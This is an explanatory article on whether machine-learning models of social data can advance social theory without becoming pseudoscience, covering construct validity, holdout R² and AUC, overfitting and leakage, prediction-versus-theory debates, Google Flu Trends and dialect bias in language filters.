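# Can AI models of social data advance social theory without becoming pseudoscience?

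## What social theory, prediction and pseudoscience mean

In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in recorded cases and applies them to new ones. Researchers now use it on data about people, such as survey answers, government records, social media posts and photographs. Their models predict how someone will vote, what a household will earn or how a person will score on a personality test. Many of these researchers also hope that a model that predicts behaviour well will help to explain it, and so improve the theories of sociology, political science and psychology.

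Researchers disagree about whether AI models of social data can advance social theory without becoming pseudoscience. In *Theory In, Theory Out*, Radford and Joseph (2020) complained that work on social data too often favours models that perform well over models based on an understanding of the society under study. Radford, who works in political science, and Joseph, who works in computer science, saw two ways for this to go wrong. In the milder one, computer science advances but social science does not. In the worse one, the field drifts toward pseudoscience as institutions use misapplied algorithms to make discriminatory decisions and researchers publish baseless claims about society. They also credit the methods with accurate forecasts of state polls in US elections and a better understanding of city neighbourhoods. Sound and unsound work can report equally high scores, so a reader has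 to know what the scores measure.

### Theories, constructs and measures

Radford and Joseph define social theory broadly, as the set of scientifically defined concepts such as race, gender, class, family and institution, together with their causes and their consequences for one another. By this definition, an accurate list of which postcodes vote for which party is not a social theory. It becomes material for one when somebody proposes which features of those places affect how people vote. The definitions matter as much as the causes. Radford and Joseph cite one theory of race in which political, economic and social forces keep remaking the line between "Black" and "White". A researcher who accepts that theory cannot treat the race column of a dataset as a fixed physical trait.

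Many of the concepts in such theories are constructs, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers measure them through something else. For partisanship, a person's attachment to a political party, Radford and Joseph list three measures from earlier research, which are whether someone votes for a single party, whom they give money to, and what topics they tweet about. These can give different results for the same person. Someone who votes only for Democrats might never donate to a campaign and tweet only about baseball. No algorithm can settle which measure is the right one to predict, because the answer depends on what partisanship is. If it is an identity, a sense of belonging to one side, then the side a person takes in an argument is better evidence than the policies that person supports.

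Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea into computer science from psychology, education and political science. They stress that validity comes in degrees and needs several kinds of evidence. To apply some of their checks to tweets as a measure of partisanship, researchers would examine whether the measure covers the whole concept or only the part that people display online, and whether it agrees with other measures already validated. They would also examine whether it mostly tracks something else, such as age, and whether it predicts things that partisanship ought to affect and that played no part in building the measure. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this last check from the usual test in computer science, which is only whether a model can predict the recorded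 answer for new cases. A model can pass that test even if the recorded answer is a poor measure of anything interesting.

Jacobs and Wallach give the example of models that US healthcare providers use to pick patients for programmes of extra care. These programmes should go to the people with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict future costs, since costs are on record and needs are not. If two patients have the same needs, the one with worse access to care tends to have lower costs. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18 percent of the patients it selected were Black. Anyone who treated the scores as measures of need would conclude that Black patients needed less care. Unequal access explains the pattern better. It is a confound, a third factor that produces a correlation and so gives a rival explanation of it.

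A mechanism is the process by which a cause brings about its effect. Suppose that tweets about hunting predict Republican votes. Hunters may come to see the party as their side in the dispute over guns and vote accordingly. People may instead side with the party first and post about hunting later to show where they belong. Or living in the countryside may lead people both to hunt and to vote Republican, in which case rural life is a confounder and hunting has no effect on the vote. A model that uses only tweets could predict votes equally well in all three cases. A scholar who wants to know why votes change has to find out which explanation is true.

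### Training, testing and holdout R²

Most of the models in this debate are supervised, meaning they learn from cases with known answers. Researchers might collect tweets from 10,000 people who also reported their vote in a survey. Each person's reported vote is the label, and their tweets, turned into numbers such as word counts, are the inputs. A program starts with a rule containing adjustable numbers, compares the rule's predictions with the labels, and repeatedly changes the numbers to reduce the error. The program learns about partisanship only through the label, so any flaw in the label as a measure of partisanship carries over into the model.

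A flexible model can reach almost zero error on its training cases by memorising their random quirks. Researchers therefore keep some cases, the held-out data, out of training and use them only for the test. Choosing among many models requires further care. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes in the lives of teenagers and their families. They picked the best model for each outcome on one part of the data and scored it on another, because using the same cases for both would have inflated its score through luck.

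Even a careful split does not prevent leakage, which occurs when training uses information that would not be available in real use. Leakage inflates the test score. If some of the tweets are from people announcing after the election how they voted, the model's input already contains the answer it is supposed to forecast.

When the label is a quantity, a common score is holdout R², the share of squared error that a model removes on held-out data, compared with always guessing the training average. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used it to report the results of a prediction contest among 160 teams:

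$$R^2_{\text{Holdout}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{Holdout}} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_{i \in \text{Holdout}} (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{Training}})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for person $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction, and $\bar{y}_{\text{Training}}$ is the average label in the training data. Suppose the label is how many times a person voted Republican in the last ten races. The training average is 5, and the held-out data cover five people.

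| Person | True value | Prediction | Model's squared error | Squared error of guessing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Carl | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dina | 8 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Emil | 9 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Sum | | | 40 | 50 |

Holdout R² is 1 − 40/50, or 0.20. The model's predictions for Ben and Dina are off the average in the right direction, but its predictions for Ana and Emil, the two strongest partisans, are no better than the average. The best entries in the contest scored roughly 0.20 for children's school grades. If the model had predicted 8 for Ana and 2 for Emil, its squared errors would sum to 106 and the score would be −1.12. Perfect prediction gives 1, but there is no lower limit, unlike in ordinary regression, where R² computed on the training data cannot fall below zero. Cantrell and colleagues got zero or less for 31 percent of their outcomes.

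A baseline is a simple model or rule that a complex model must beat to justify its complexity. Guessing the average is the weakest possible baseline, and a model that beats it may not beat a stronger one. For the height of 15-year-olds, the best of the many models that Cantrell and colleagues trained scored 0.62, but so did a regression on just two facts, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine.

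### AUC, and why 0.81 is not 81 percent

For yes-or-no labels researchers often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The name refers to a graph, but the number has a plainer meaning, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, set out for doctors: take every possible pair of one positive and one negative case, and count how often the model gives the positive case the higher score. With $N^{+}$ positive cases scored $s_i^{+}$ and $N^{-}$ negative cases scored $s_j^{-}$, and with ties counting as half,

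$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N^{+}N^{-}} \sum_{i=1}^{N^{+}} \sum_{j=1}^{N^{-}} \left( \mathbb{1}[s_i^{+} > s_j^{-}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i^{+} = s_j^{-}] \right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model scores people for how likely they are to be Republicans. Four actual Republicans get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four Democrats get 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2. There are 16 pairs of one Republican and one Democrat, and the model ranks 13 of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.81. To classify people, someone has to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model gets six of the eight people right, or 75 percent. Dividing every score by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues do with a model for ovarian cancer, leaves the order of the scores and the AUC unchanged. But every score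 now falls below the cutoff, so the model classifies all eight people as Democrats and is right half the time.

The gap matters more when one group is rare. The best-known AUC of 0.81 in this field comes from a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained a model to tell gay men from straight men using a single photograph from a dating site. With five photographs per man, the AUC rose to 0.91. In *Author Note*, their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang consider 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. At an AUC of 0.91, the 100 men with the highest scores would include 47 gay men and 53 straight men. They also concede that a rule that calls everyone straight would classify 93 percent of the men correctly. That rule has an AUC of 0.5 because it gives every man the same score.

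People on both sides of that argument have blurred the distinction. In their note, the researchers call the 91 percent an "accuracy". Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), who criticised the study in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, wrote that the algorithm classified 70 to 80 percent of the test cases correctly. That looks very much like a misreading of the AUCs as shares of people.

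### Language models

A language model is trained in the same way, on very large amounts of text. The label at each point is the next word or piece of a word, so nobody has to record answers by hand. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers usually train a large language model (LLM) further, on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions. Social scientists use LLMs in two different ways. They may ask one to label data, for instance to judge whether a tweet takes the Republican side. The LLM is then a measuring instrument, and they have to establish its construct validity. In an LLM social simulation, they instead have LLMs play the part of people, alone or interacting. For example, they may ask an LLM to answer a survey as a 60-year-old farmer from Iowa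 would. Leakage is hard to rule out in such a simulation, since the training text may include articles that report on that survey.

### Pseudoscience, error and fraud

Pseudoscience is work presented as science that departs seriously from the standards that make scientific claims trustworthy. Radford and Joseph give the example of physiognomy, the old attempt to explain behaviour by body type. It combined poor theory with sloppy measurement and ended up confirming the privileges of scientists and other elites. They cite critics who see physiognomy returning in models that infer criminality or sexuality from faces.

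Pseudoscience differs from bad science in its sustained promotion of a doctrine, often with defences that keep out contrary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised 2025) describes a hypothetical biochemist who misreads one faulty experiment as proof that a certain protein is essential to muscle contraction, and another who does sloppy work on various questions. In ordinary usage, both are doing bad science. A third biochemist who runs one sloppy experiment after another, and always takes them to prove the same rejected claim about that protein, is doing pseudoscience. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will probably change their mind when colleagues produce good arguments, whereas a creationist typically evades such arguments.

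Unlike fraud, pseudoscience requires no invented data or intent to deceive. A scientist who invents data to win a promotion knows that the results are false and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tends to keep them in line with accepted theory because a surprising finding raises the risk of getting caught. A team can collect genuine photographs, keep its held-out cases properly separate, report a correct AUC, and still make a claim about human nature that the AUC does not support. If the team drops the claim once someone points out a confound, it made a mistake. If the same claim returns in study after study with the objection unanswered, the work is closer to pseudoscience than to a mistake, though philosophers have not agreed on a general rule for drawing the line.

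### Where researchers part

Some researchers argue that theories of society should be accepted or rejected based on how well they predict unseen cases. Radford and Joseph argue that theory has to guide every step of modelling, from choosing the question to interpreting the result. Others doubt that models can find laws of society, because they think society has no fixed laws.

These positions disagree about several kinds of work. One dispute is whether a model that makes accurate predictions from faces detects something about character or only how people groom and photograph themselves. Another is how many published scores in general would survive a search for leakage and other faults. Poor predictions of people's lives may reflect weak theories, thin data or lives that nobody could predict. With opaque models, the question is how anyone can get a theory from a rule too complicated to read.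 Critics of LLM social simulation doubt that a model's answers can stand in for those of the people it imitates. When AI systems do social science themselves, it is unclear whether they produce new theory or only more papers.

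## The case for judging theories by prediction

In *Common sense and sociological explanations*, Watts (2014) argued that his fellow sociologists confuse explanations that make sense with explanations that identify causes. A plausible account of why a crowd rioted or a firm failed can still be wrong. Watts wanted sociologists to test their explanations by using them to predict cases that were not used to develop those explanations.

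### Stories that make sense afterwards

People usually explain one another's behaviour by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and Watts points out that social scientists do the same. To explain why some teachers alter their pupils' test answers, for example, they ask what a teacher stands to gain and how likely she is to get caught. The method works well among friends and colleagues, whose circumstances are familiar and who soon correct a wrong guess, but sociologists apply it to strangers and distant events, where they get little correction.

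People also fill in the details of an imagined situation without noticing, and small details can change what people do. In one experiment that Watts cites, shoppers bought more German wine when German music was playing. Group behavior is even harder to explain. Watts borrows a model from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which each member of a crowd joins a riot once enough others have joined. Suppose one person out of 100 riots unprompted, another joins after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on, up to a person who needs to see 99. All 100 end up rioting. Now suppose the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead. Nobody follows the first rioter. An observer would probably describe an angry mob in the first case and a peaceful crowd with a single troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

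After the energy company Enron collapsed, people offered many explanations and drew lessons from them about how to run a company. These lessons assumed that the same faults would endanger other firms. But when critics asked for evidence from other firms, the proponents replied that their explanations applied only to Enron. They could then only imagine that Enron would have survived without those faults. Watts borrows the term "causal story" for this kind of account, which uses the language of causes without evidence for them.

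Watts's remedy is to build an explanation from some cases, use it to predict another case of the same kind, and check the result. The predicted case may lie in the past, and the prediction may be only that one thing makes another more likely. Many sociologists reject this standard because they take prediction to mean naming future events with near certainty. For Watts, a prediction may also concern an overall pattern. In an online experiment with more than 14,000 participants, he and two colleagues tested the idea that when people can see what others have chosen, the success of songs becomes both more unequal and harder to predict. Their theory could not predict which songs would become hits, but the experiment could still have proved it wrong.

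Watts considers prediction necessary but not sufficient for a causal explanation. For example, the type of school people attended may predict their income well without showing whether private schools raise incomes, since the families who choose private schools differ from others in other ways.

Watts expected sociologists to find tested explanations less satisfying. One study he praises found that the people who gain most from college are the least likely to go, and tested this in two surveys. The pattern was strong for men in the national survey and for women in a Wisconsin survey, but close to zero for women nationally and for men in Wisconsin, so the results supported only a weaker claim. Watts also forecast that tests on unseen cases would show that theories account for less than their authors suggest, and the modest scores in the contest among 160 teams fit that forecast.

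In *Verstehen for Sociology*, Turco and Zuckerman (2017) defended verstehen, the attempt to understand actions from the actor's point of view. Watts answered that they disagreed with him less than they thought. He had allowed that such understanding can be a source of hypotheses to test.

### How fitting the past rewards the wrong model

Researchers who use statistics can still end up explaining things after the fact. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argued in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* that psychologists usually judge a model by how well it fits the data they used to build it, and that this rewards overfitting, which means fitting the random quirks of that data.

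Suppose a psychologist measures 20 traits in 50 students to explain their exam results. A regression weights the traits to minimise the squared error for those 50 students. The results depend partly on the traits and partly on chance, such as who slept badly. In a sample this small, some traits will happen to correlate with the chance part, and the regression will give them weight for it. Adding a trait therefore improves the fit even if the trait is irrelevant. Those chance correlations won't carry over to a new group of students, so the weights based on them add error to the predictions.

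A standard approximation shows how large the illusion can be. If the traits really account for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the population, and there are $p$ traits and $N$ people, the average R² in the sample is roughly

$$\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{p}{N-1}$$

With 20 worthless traits and 50 students, $\rho^2$ is zero, but the regression still appears to explain 20/49 of the variance, or 41 percent. Yarkoni and Westfall consider 20 weak predictors whose true share of the variance is 0.07. In a sample of 50, the average R² is 0.45, which matches the formula, but the fitted equation explains an average of only 0.02 of the variance in new people. The problem almost disappears with 200 people and five strong predictors, where the average is 0.32 in the sample and 0.30 in new people.

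Researchers can also overfit by trying several ways of cleaning the data, or several outcomes, and keeping whatever gives a good result. Yarkoni and Westfall call this procedural overfitting. They cite a survey in which 56 percent of psychologists admitted to stopping data collection once they saw that their results were statistically significant, and 38 percent admitted to looking at the results before deciding whether to exclude data. Even a moderate amount of freedom in making these choices can produce false positives more than 60 percent of the time.

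Their main remedy is cross-validation. A researcher splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The average of the ten scores estimates how well the model would do on new people. To prevent leakage, the researcher has to redo any choice between methods within each round.

Honest testing tends to shrink results. Yarkoni and Westfall describe a careful study of 692 adolescents that used brain scans, genes and behaviour at 14 to predict binge drinking at 16, with 70 percent accuracy against 55 percent by chance. But smoking at 14 correlated at 0.75 with later binge drinking, so a doctor could have done almost as well by asking the teenagers whether they smoked. *Putting Psychology to the Test* (2021) argues that engineers learn of their mistakes when bridges fall down, but a psychologist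 can misunderstand a standard statistical test for a whole career without any result exposing the error.

The strongest objection is that a false model can predict better than a true one, as Yarkoni and Westfall themselves stress. If the true model is complicated and the data are few, researchers cannot estimate all its weights precisely, and a simpler model with the wrong structure makes smaller errors. The lasso, a popular method, takes advantage of this by penalising large weights. It shrinks all the weights and sets many to zero, sometimes including those of real causes. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns researchers against reading such deliberately distorted models as explanations.

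This seems right, so the model with the best score is not automatically the best theory. But the point does less to weaken the complaint about untested theories. Yarkoni and Westfall want psychologists to shift some of their effort toward prediction, while still regarding well-designed randomised experiments as the best evidence about causes.

### How choices about the task change the score

Researchers can use predictions to decide between theories only if they agree on what to predict and how to score the predictions. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) showed how much these choices matter in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*. They studied cascades on Twitter, the chains of reposts that start when one user shares a link, using posts from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular websites. A simple model predicted the size of each cascade using only the average spread of the same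 user's earlier posts.

They kept the data source and the model fixed and changed only the task, the score and the cases they included. Two researchers could each make defensible choices and reach different conclusions. One who asked whether a cascade would pass some threshold, and reported the AUC on a subset of the data, could call the predictions "extremely accurate". Another who tried to predict the size of every cascade, and reported R², would conclude that the model left 60 percent of the variance unexplained.

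Some scores are especially easy to misread because success is rare. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016), the source of the Twitter data, fewer than 3 percent of cascades reached ten users. Always predicting that a cascade would fall short of ten users would therefore be right more than 97 percent of the time, even more often than the rule that calls every man straight.

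The timing of a prediction also matters. Some studies watch a cascade for a while before predicting its final size, which Hofman and colleagues call peeking. It is like predicting a film's total takings after its opening weekend. Peeking improves the forecasts, but they then depend on the post or film already being popular and do little to explain why it is.

Hofman and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on common tasks, with public data, strong baselines and independent scoring. Where no common task exists, researchers should report several scores and disclose all the choices they made. Researchers who claim to have confirmed a hypothesis should have registered their predictions and methods in advance.

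Even a fair score has to be compared with a baseline. Martin and colleagues built much richer models from up to 852 million posts, training them on three weeks of data and testing them on the following week. With only the content of the posts, R² stayed below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought it close to 0.2. Their best models also used the past success of the user's posts and reached 0.48, but past success alone did almost as well.

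The missing half could mean that the models lacked important information, or that luck decides much of what spreads. Martin and colleagues express the limit as follows. Let $S$ be success and $Q$ everything stable about a post and its author that affects it, which they call skill. The best R² that any model can reach is

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid Q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

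Luck's share of the variance is the fraction that remains among posts with the same skill. If that share is half, a perfect theory scores 0.5. The researchers suspect that much of the unexplained variance on Twitter is luck, but they could not rule out missing information. A low score therefore counts heavily against a theory only if there is reason to think a better score was possible, and for most social questions nobody knows the maximum.

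### Four kinds of modelling

A later paper that Watts co-wrote, *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021), tries to combine prediction with the study of causes. It sorts studies by whether they focus on the effects of particular features or on predicting outcomes, and by whether they deal with a situation as it stands or one that somebody changes. This gives four kinds of modelling. To use an invented example, a researcher might study how the distance to a polling station affects turnout.

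| | Focus on features and effects | Focus on predicting outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | **Descriptive:** report that turnout was lower in streets farther from a polling station. | **Predictive:** use age, past voting, distance and anything else on record to forecast who will vote next time if the stations stay where they are. |
| Something changes | **Explanatory:** compare streets whose station moved away with similar streets whose station stayed, to estimate what an extra kilometre does to turnout. | **Integrative:** before a city closes half its stations, use the estimated effect of distance to forecast turnout in every street, then check the forecast against the result. |

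The predictive model might score well by relying on past voting and ignoring distance, which would make it useless to a city that is planning closures. The explanatory estimate might be correct for the streets in the study but wrong elsewhere, such as in a city with better buses. The integrative forecast can expose either failure because it has to get both the effect of distance and its importance in a new place roughly right.

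According to the Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, such work is rare. The lab's summary of the paper recommends testing models outside the domain they came from and alternating between predictive and explanatory work. It also recommends labelling each study by which of the four kinds of modelling it uses, which would make it harder to pass off a good forecast of an unchanged situation as knowledge of causes.

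### Ranking theories of state collapse

Mökander and Schroeder (2021), in *AI and Social Theory*, extend the argument to theories of whole societies. They propose using AI systems to rank rival theories by how well each fits the evidence, and give the sociologist Randall Collins's theory of why states break down as an example.

In Collins's model, a state with ample resources and few enemies at its borders tends to win wars and gain territory. But a larger territory is harder to supply and defend, and it can leave the state surrounded by rivals. Once the state has stretched its resources too far, it loses legitimacy, meaning that people stop accepting its right to rule, and it may break down. Another sociologist, Jonathan Turner, restated the theory with three causes that add up: war between empires, expansion beyond what a state can supply, and enemies' adoption of its superior technology.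 An analyst could write this as

$$\text{risk of collapse} = a + b_1(\text{war}) + b_2(\text{over-extension}) + b_3(\text{enemy technology})$$

where the theory requires $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ to be positive.

Mökander and Schroeder only sketch how theories would compete, but they point to existing historical datasets that could supply the evidence. To test Collins's theory, researchers would need a measure of each cause for many states and periods. Over-extension can't be observed directly, so they might measure it by the distance from the capital to the frontier or by the cost of supplying the army. They would also record which states broke down, and they would test rival theories on the same cases. For the Soviet Union, one rival explanation is that knowledge did not circulate openly, and another is that the regime lost its legitimacy because economic growth was weak. The system would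 rank the theories by their fit, and where the fit was incomplete, it would generate a new hypothesis or bring in new data and try again. To avoid overfitting, it would have to rank the theories on states that were not used to build them.

Suppose Collins's model gives an over-extended state a high risk of collapse, but the state survives for decades. One miss is weak evidence against the model, because it predicts probabilities. If the model repeatedly did worse than its rivals on unseen states, it would fall in the ranking. Researchers would still have to work out whether the theory was false, over-extension was poorly measured, or another cause was missing. In Mökander and Schroeder's scheme, they would then revise the theory. The revised theory must also predict new cases, because otherwise its supporters could explain away every miss.

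Collins first published his prediction of the Soviet collapse in 1980, about a decade before it happened. That is impressive, but Martin and colleagues warn that nobody can judge accuracy from isolated predictions, especially ones picked out after the event. It is also easy to overfit a theory of imperial collapse, because there have been few empires and there are many possible causes. Watts criticized rational-choice explanations of revolutions and other historical events for this kind of overfitting.

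Mökander and Schroeder leave open whether Collins's theory is better than its rivals, and they concede that current AI lacks some abilities the full programme needs. They suggest testing the theory on China and the United States. Their definition of state breakdown includes a radical change from authoritarian to democratic politics, or the reverse, even if the state keeps its territory. A fair test would have to specify in advance how large the change must be and set a deadline for it, or almost any upheaval could count as a successful prediction.

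### The "end of theory" and Google Flu Trends

All these writers want prediction to improve theories. Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, went much further in his 2008 essay "The End of Theory". He argued that with enough data, researchers could predict what people do from correlations alone, so they no longer needed to ask why people do it.

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched the same year, looked like a good example. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, reports how many patients visit doctors with flu-like illness, but only after a delay. Google's researchers looked for search terms whose popularity had risen and fallen with the official figures, then used current searches to estimate flu levels. Martin and colleagues say this early work aimed to predict the CDC's figures two weeks before publication. The method required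 no theory of how flu spreads or why people search for it.

In the winter of 2012–13, Google's flu estimates ran far above the official figures. A much simpler baseline that projected current flu levels from CDC reports a few weeks old was more accurate. Google had chosen its search terms from an enormous pool, so some could match the flu figures by chance or because they also peaked in winter. People's reasons for searching can also change. News of a bad flu season may lead healthy people to look up symptoms, and Google's changes to its search engine can affect what people type. Researchers can't tell from a model built only on correlations that this has happened.

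Researchers who favoured prediction still saw value in search data. Combining the searches with the older official reports gave better estimates than either did alone. Alessandro Vespignani, who wrote a well-known critique of Flu Trends with three others, later co-wrote the 2021 paper that called for integrative modelling. The episode weakens Anderson's position much more than Watts's, because researchers exposed the failure by comparing predictions with new data and with a simple baseline, and Watts wants sociologists to test their own theories in the same way.

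## The case for theory at every step of modelling

Hofman and colleagues want researchers to agree on common prediction tasks, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are worth sharing. Radford and Joseph argue that every step of modelling involves a decision of this kind, which neither a better algorithm nor a higher score can settle. They write that researchers often use whatever data is at hand and rely on intuition for the rest, and they want researchers to use social theory instead.

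### Choosing the problem and the outcome

Most American elections are easy to predict just by knowing who already holds the seat. Radford and Joseph attribute this to polarization, campaign finance laws and gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. A model tested on all races can therefore score highly without teaching researchers much about politics. In competitive races the next best predictor is polling, but polls are expensive and cover only the most prominent contests. Radford and Joseph conclude that researchers should work on estimating opinion in competitive races with few polls. Comparing scores would not have identified this problem, because scores only rank models of the same problem.

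Researchers who study partisanship in tweets then need a label. The terms "liberal" and "conservative" have only recently lined up with the Democratic and Republican parties, though they may seem like natural labels. Radford and Joseph give the example of Donald Trump, who supported public health care in his campaign and criticized the war in Iraq. A model that infers party from policy positions might place him near the centre. But if partisanship is an identity, he was a populist Republican, and the better label is the party a person identifies with.

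Jacobs and Wallach offer a systematic way to examine such choices. They first consider whether a measure is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree if the thing measured has not changed. Many US school districts rate teachers by how much their pupils' test scores improve. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Jacobs and Wallach then divide construct validity into seven aspects.

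| Aspect | What researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the measurements look plausible | Clifford's jump from 6 to 96 does not. |
| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | As a measure of crime, arrests include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest. |
| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with established measures | Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
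| Discriminant validity | Whether it picks up some other construct | Healthcare costs partly reflect access to care. |
| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related things that played no part in building it | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports interesting hypotheses about the construct | Low income goes with poor health, as theories of social status would suggest, but wealthy students often have low incomes and good health. |
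| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measurements | Teachers rated by test scores may spend lessons drilling pupils for the test. |

### Which English counts as English

Researchers who study opinion on Twitter often use software to filter out tweets in other languages. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, tested how such software handles African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They matched the locations of tweets to census data to find which words were associated with Black and with white neighbourhoods, then collected tweets from users whose vocabulary leaned strongly one way or the other. A popular program, langid.py, classified 13.2 percent of the African-American group's tweets as not English, against 7.6 percent of the white group's. The researchers read 300 tweets that langid.py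 or Twitter's own software had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. Langid.py classified one user's tweet, "my phone finna die", where "finna" means "is about to", as Danish with more than 99.9 percent confidence.

Length was a possible confound, because these programs do worse on short texts. A follow-up paper, *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017), compared tweets of similar length and found a gap in 15 of 16 comparisons. For tweets of five words or fewer, Twitter's software recognised 73.7 percent of the white group's tweets as English but only 54.0 percent of the African-American group's. An analyst who kept only those marked as English would underestimate the frequency of African-American opinions relative to white ones by 27 percent. With this software, the gap disappeared above ten words, but 42 percent of the African-American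 group's tweets had five words or fewer.

Programmers can repair this fault once they know about it. The 2016 team combined langid.py with their own model of neighbourhood vocabulary and raised the share of African-American tweets recognised as English from 80.1 to 99.5 percent. But langid.py had done well on a wide range of test texts, so its test results did not reveal the problem. Researchers had to regard the dialect as a form of English, as sociolinguists do, before they could count the rejections as errors.

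Similar filters now affect the text that developers use to train LLMs. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 large collections of this text. In all but one, which was limited to educational material, a classifier found African-American English in 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents. The makers of one collection had removed any document containing a banned word. By the researchers' counts, this cut about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those in African-American English. Most of the 16 automated filters they tested also favoured the English associated with white Americans. The exact percentages are uncertain because three native speakers of the dialect found its features in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

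### Features that mix offending with policing

Radford and Joseph discuss models of recidivism, which predict whether a released prisoner will return to prison. The outcome depends on what the person does, but also on what police, prosecutors and judges do. The sociologist David Sudnow described how prosecutors develop routines for what they see as typical crimes and defendants, including which plea deals to offer. A model without features (inputs) that represent these processes can still predict well, but nobody can tell what it has detected.

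Suppose that 20 percent of released prisoners reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. The police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first, which they patrol heavily, and a quarter in the second, so the re-arrest rates are 10 and 5 percent. A model that uses home addresses will correctly predict, even on held-out data, that the re-arrest rate is twice as high in the first neighbourhood. Anyone who reads its scores as a tendency to commit crime will conclude that released prisoners there are twice as dangerous, although they reoffend at the same rate. More arrest records would not correct this mistake, but they would make it look better supported.

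### Annotators who disagree about a concept

Some labels aren't recorded anywhere, so people have to supply them by reading the data. When these annotators disagree, engineers often look for better annotators, collect more answers or combine the answers differently. None of this helps much if the annotators disagree about what the concept being labelled means.

Joseph, Wei and Carley (2016), in *Exploring Patterns of Identity Usage in Tweets*, wanted to find words in tweets that refer to people's identities. Non-experts labelled them unreliably, even after discussing the task. The researchers then borrowed a definition of identity from Affect Control Theory, a sociological theory about how shared feelings toward identities such as "mother" or "thief" shape what people do and expect of one another. The definition covers social roles, such as "nurse", group memberships, such as "Democrat",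 and categories based on a trait, such as "redhead". According to Radford and Joseph, label quality rose significantly once the researchers used this definition and annotations from specialists in the theory.

The researchers changed both the definition and the annotators, so it is hard to tell how much the definition contributed. Agreement also does not establish validity, since specialists in one theory may agree because they share its blind spots. Radford and Joseph also recommend cognitive interviewing, in which researchers ask potential annotators how they understand the concept and then watch them apply it to test cases. This could reveal a disagreement about meaning before anyone labels thousands of tweets.

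### Choosing a model by its rank

Researchers also have to choose among many kinds of model. A topic model, for example, groups words that tend to occur together into topics and describes each document as a mixture of them. Versions exist for short texts, authors, communities of authors and much else. Radford and Joseph favour the Structural Topic Model, in which researchers specify the factors they expect to influence the topics. One study used it to examine the theory that contrarian campaigns by well-funded organizations had driven polarization over climate change.

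Many researchers instead pick the method that leads the benchmarks, the standard tests computer scientists use to compare methods. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute that the leading method will also be the best for any sociological question. They used 238,892 essays by 59,723 applicants to the University of California to predict the applicants' scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test. An earlier study had combined a type of topic model from 2006 with linear regression and reached an R² of 0.486. Replacing the regression with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, raised this only to 0.495. BERTopic, a newer topic model based on a neural network, reached an R² of about 0.05. Another neural network, with 484,200 adjustable parameters, had a typical error of about 143 points, compared with 125 for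 the original method.

The older method also gave results readers could understand. For instance, students who wrote about taking part in debates tended to have higher SAT scores. XGBoost's gain of one percentage point hardly makes up for losing that clarity.

This experiment is stronger evidence against benchmark rankings than for theory. The older method had the better prediction score, and the researchers found this by trying many methods on their own data, which is also what they recommend. They ran the comparison in 2020, on a single dataset and without any LLMs, so it is weak evidence of how today's methods would do. Alvero and colleagues also warn against a "state-of-the-art-fallacy fallacy", the belief that the newest methods never suit social science.

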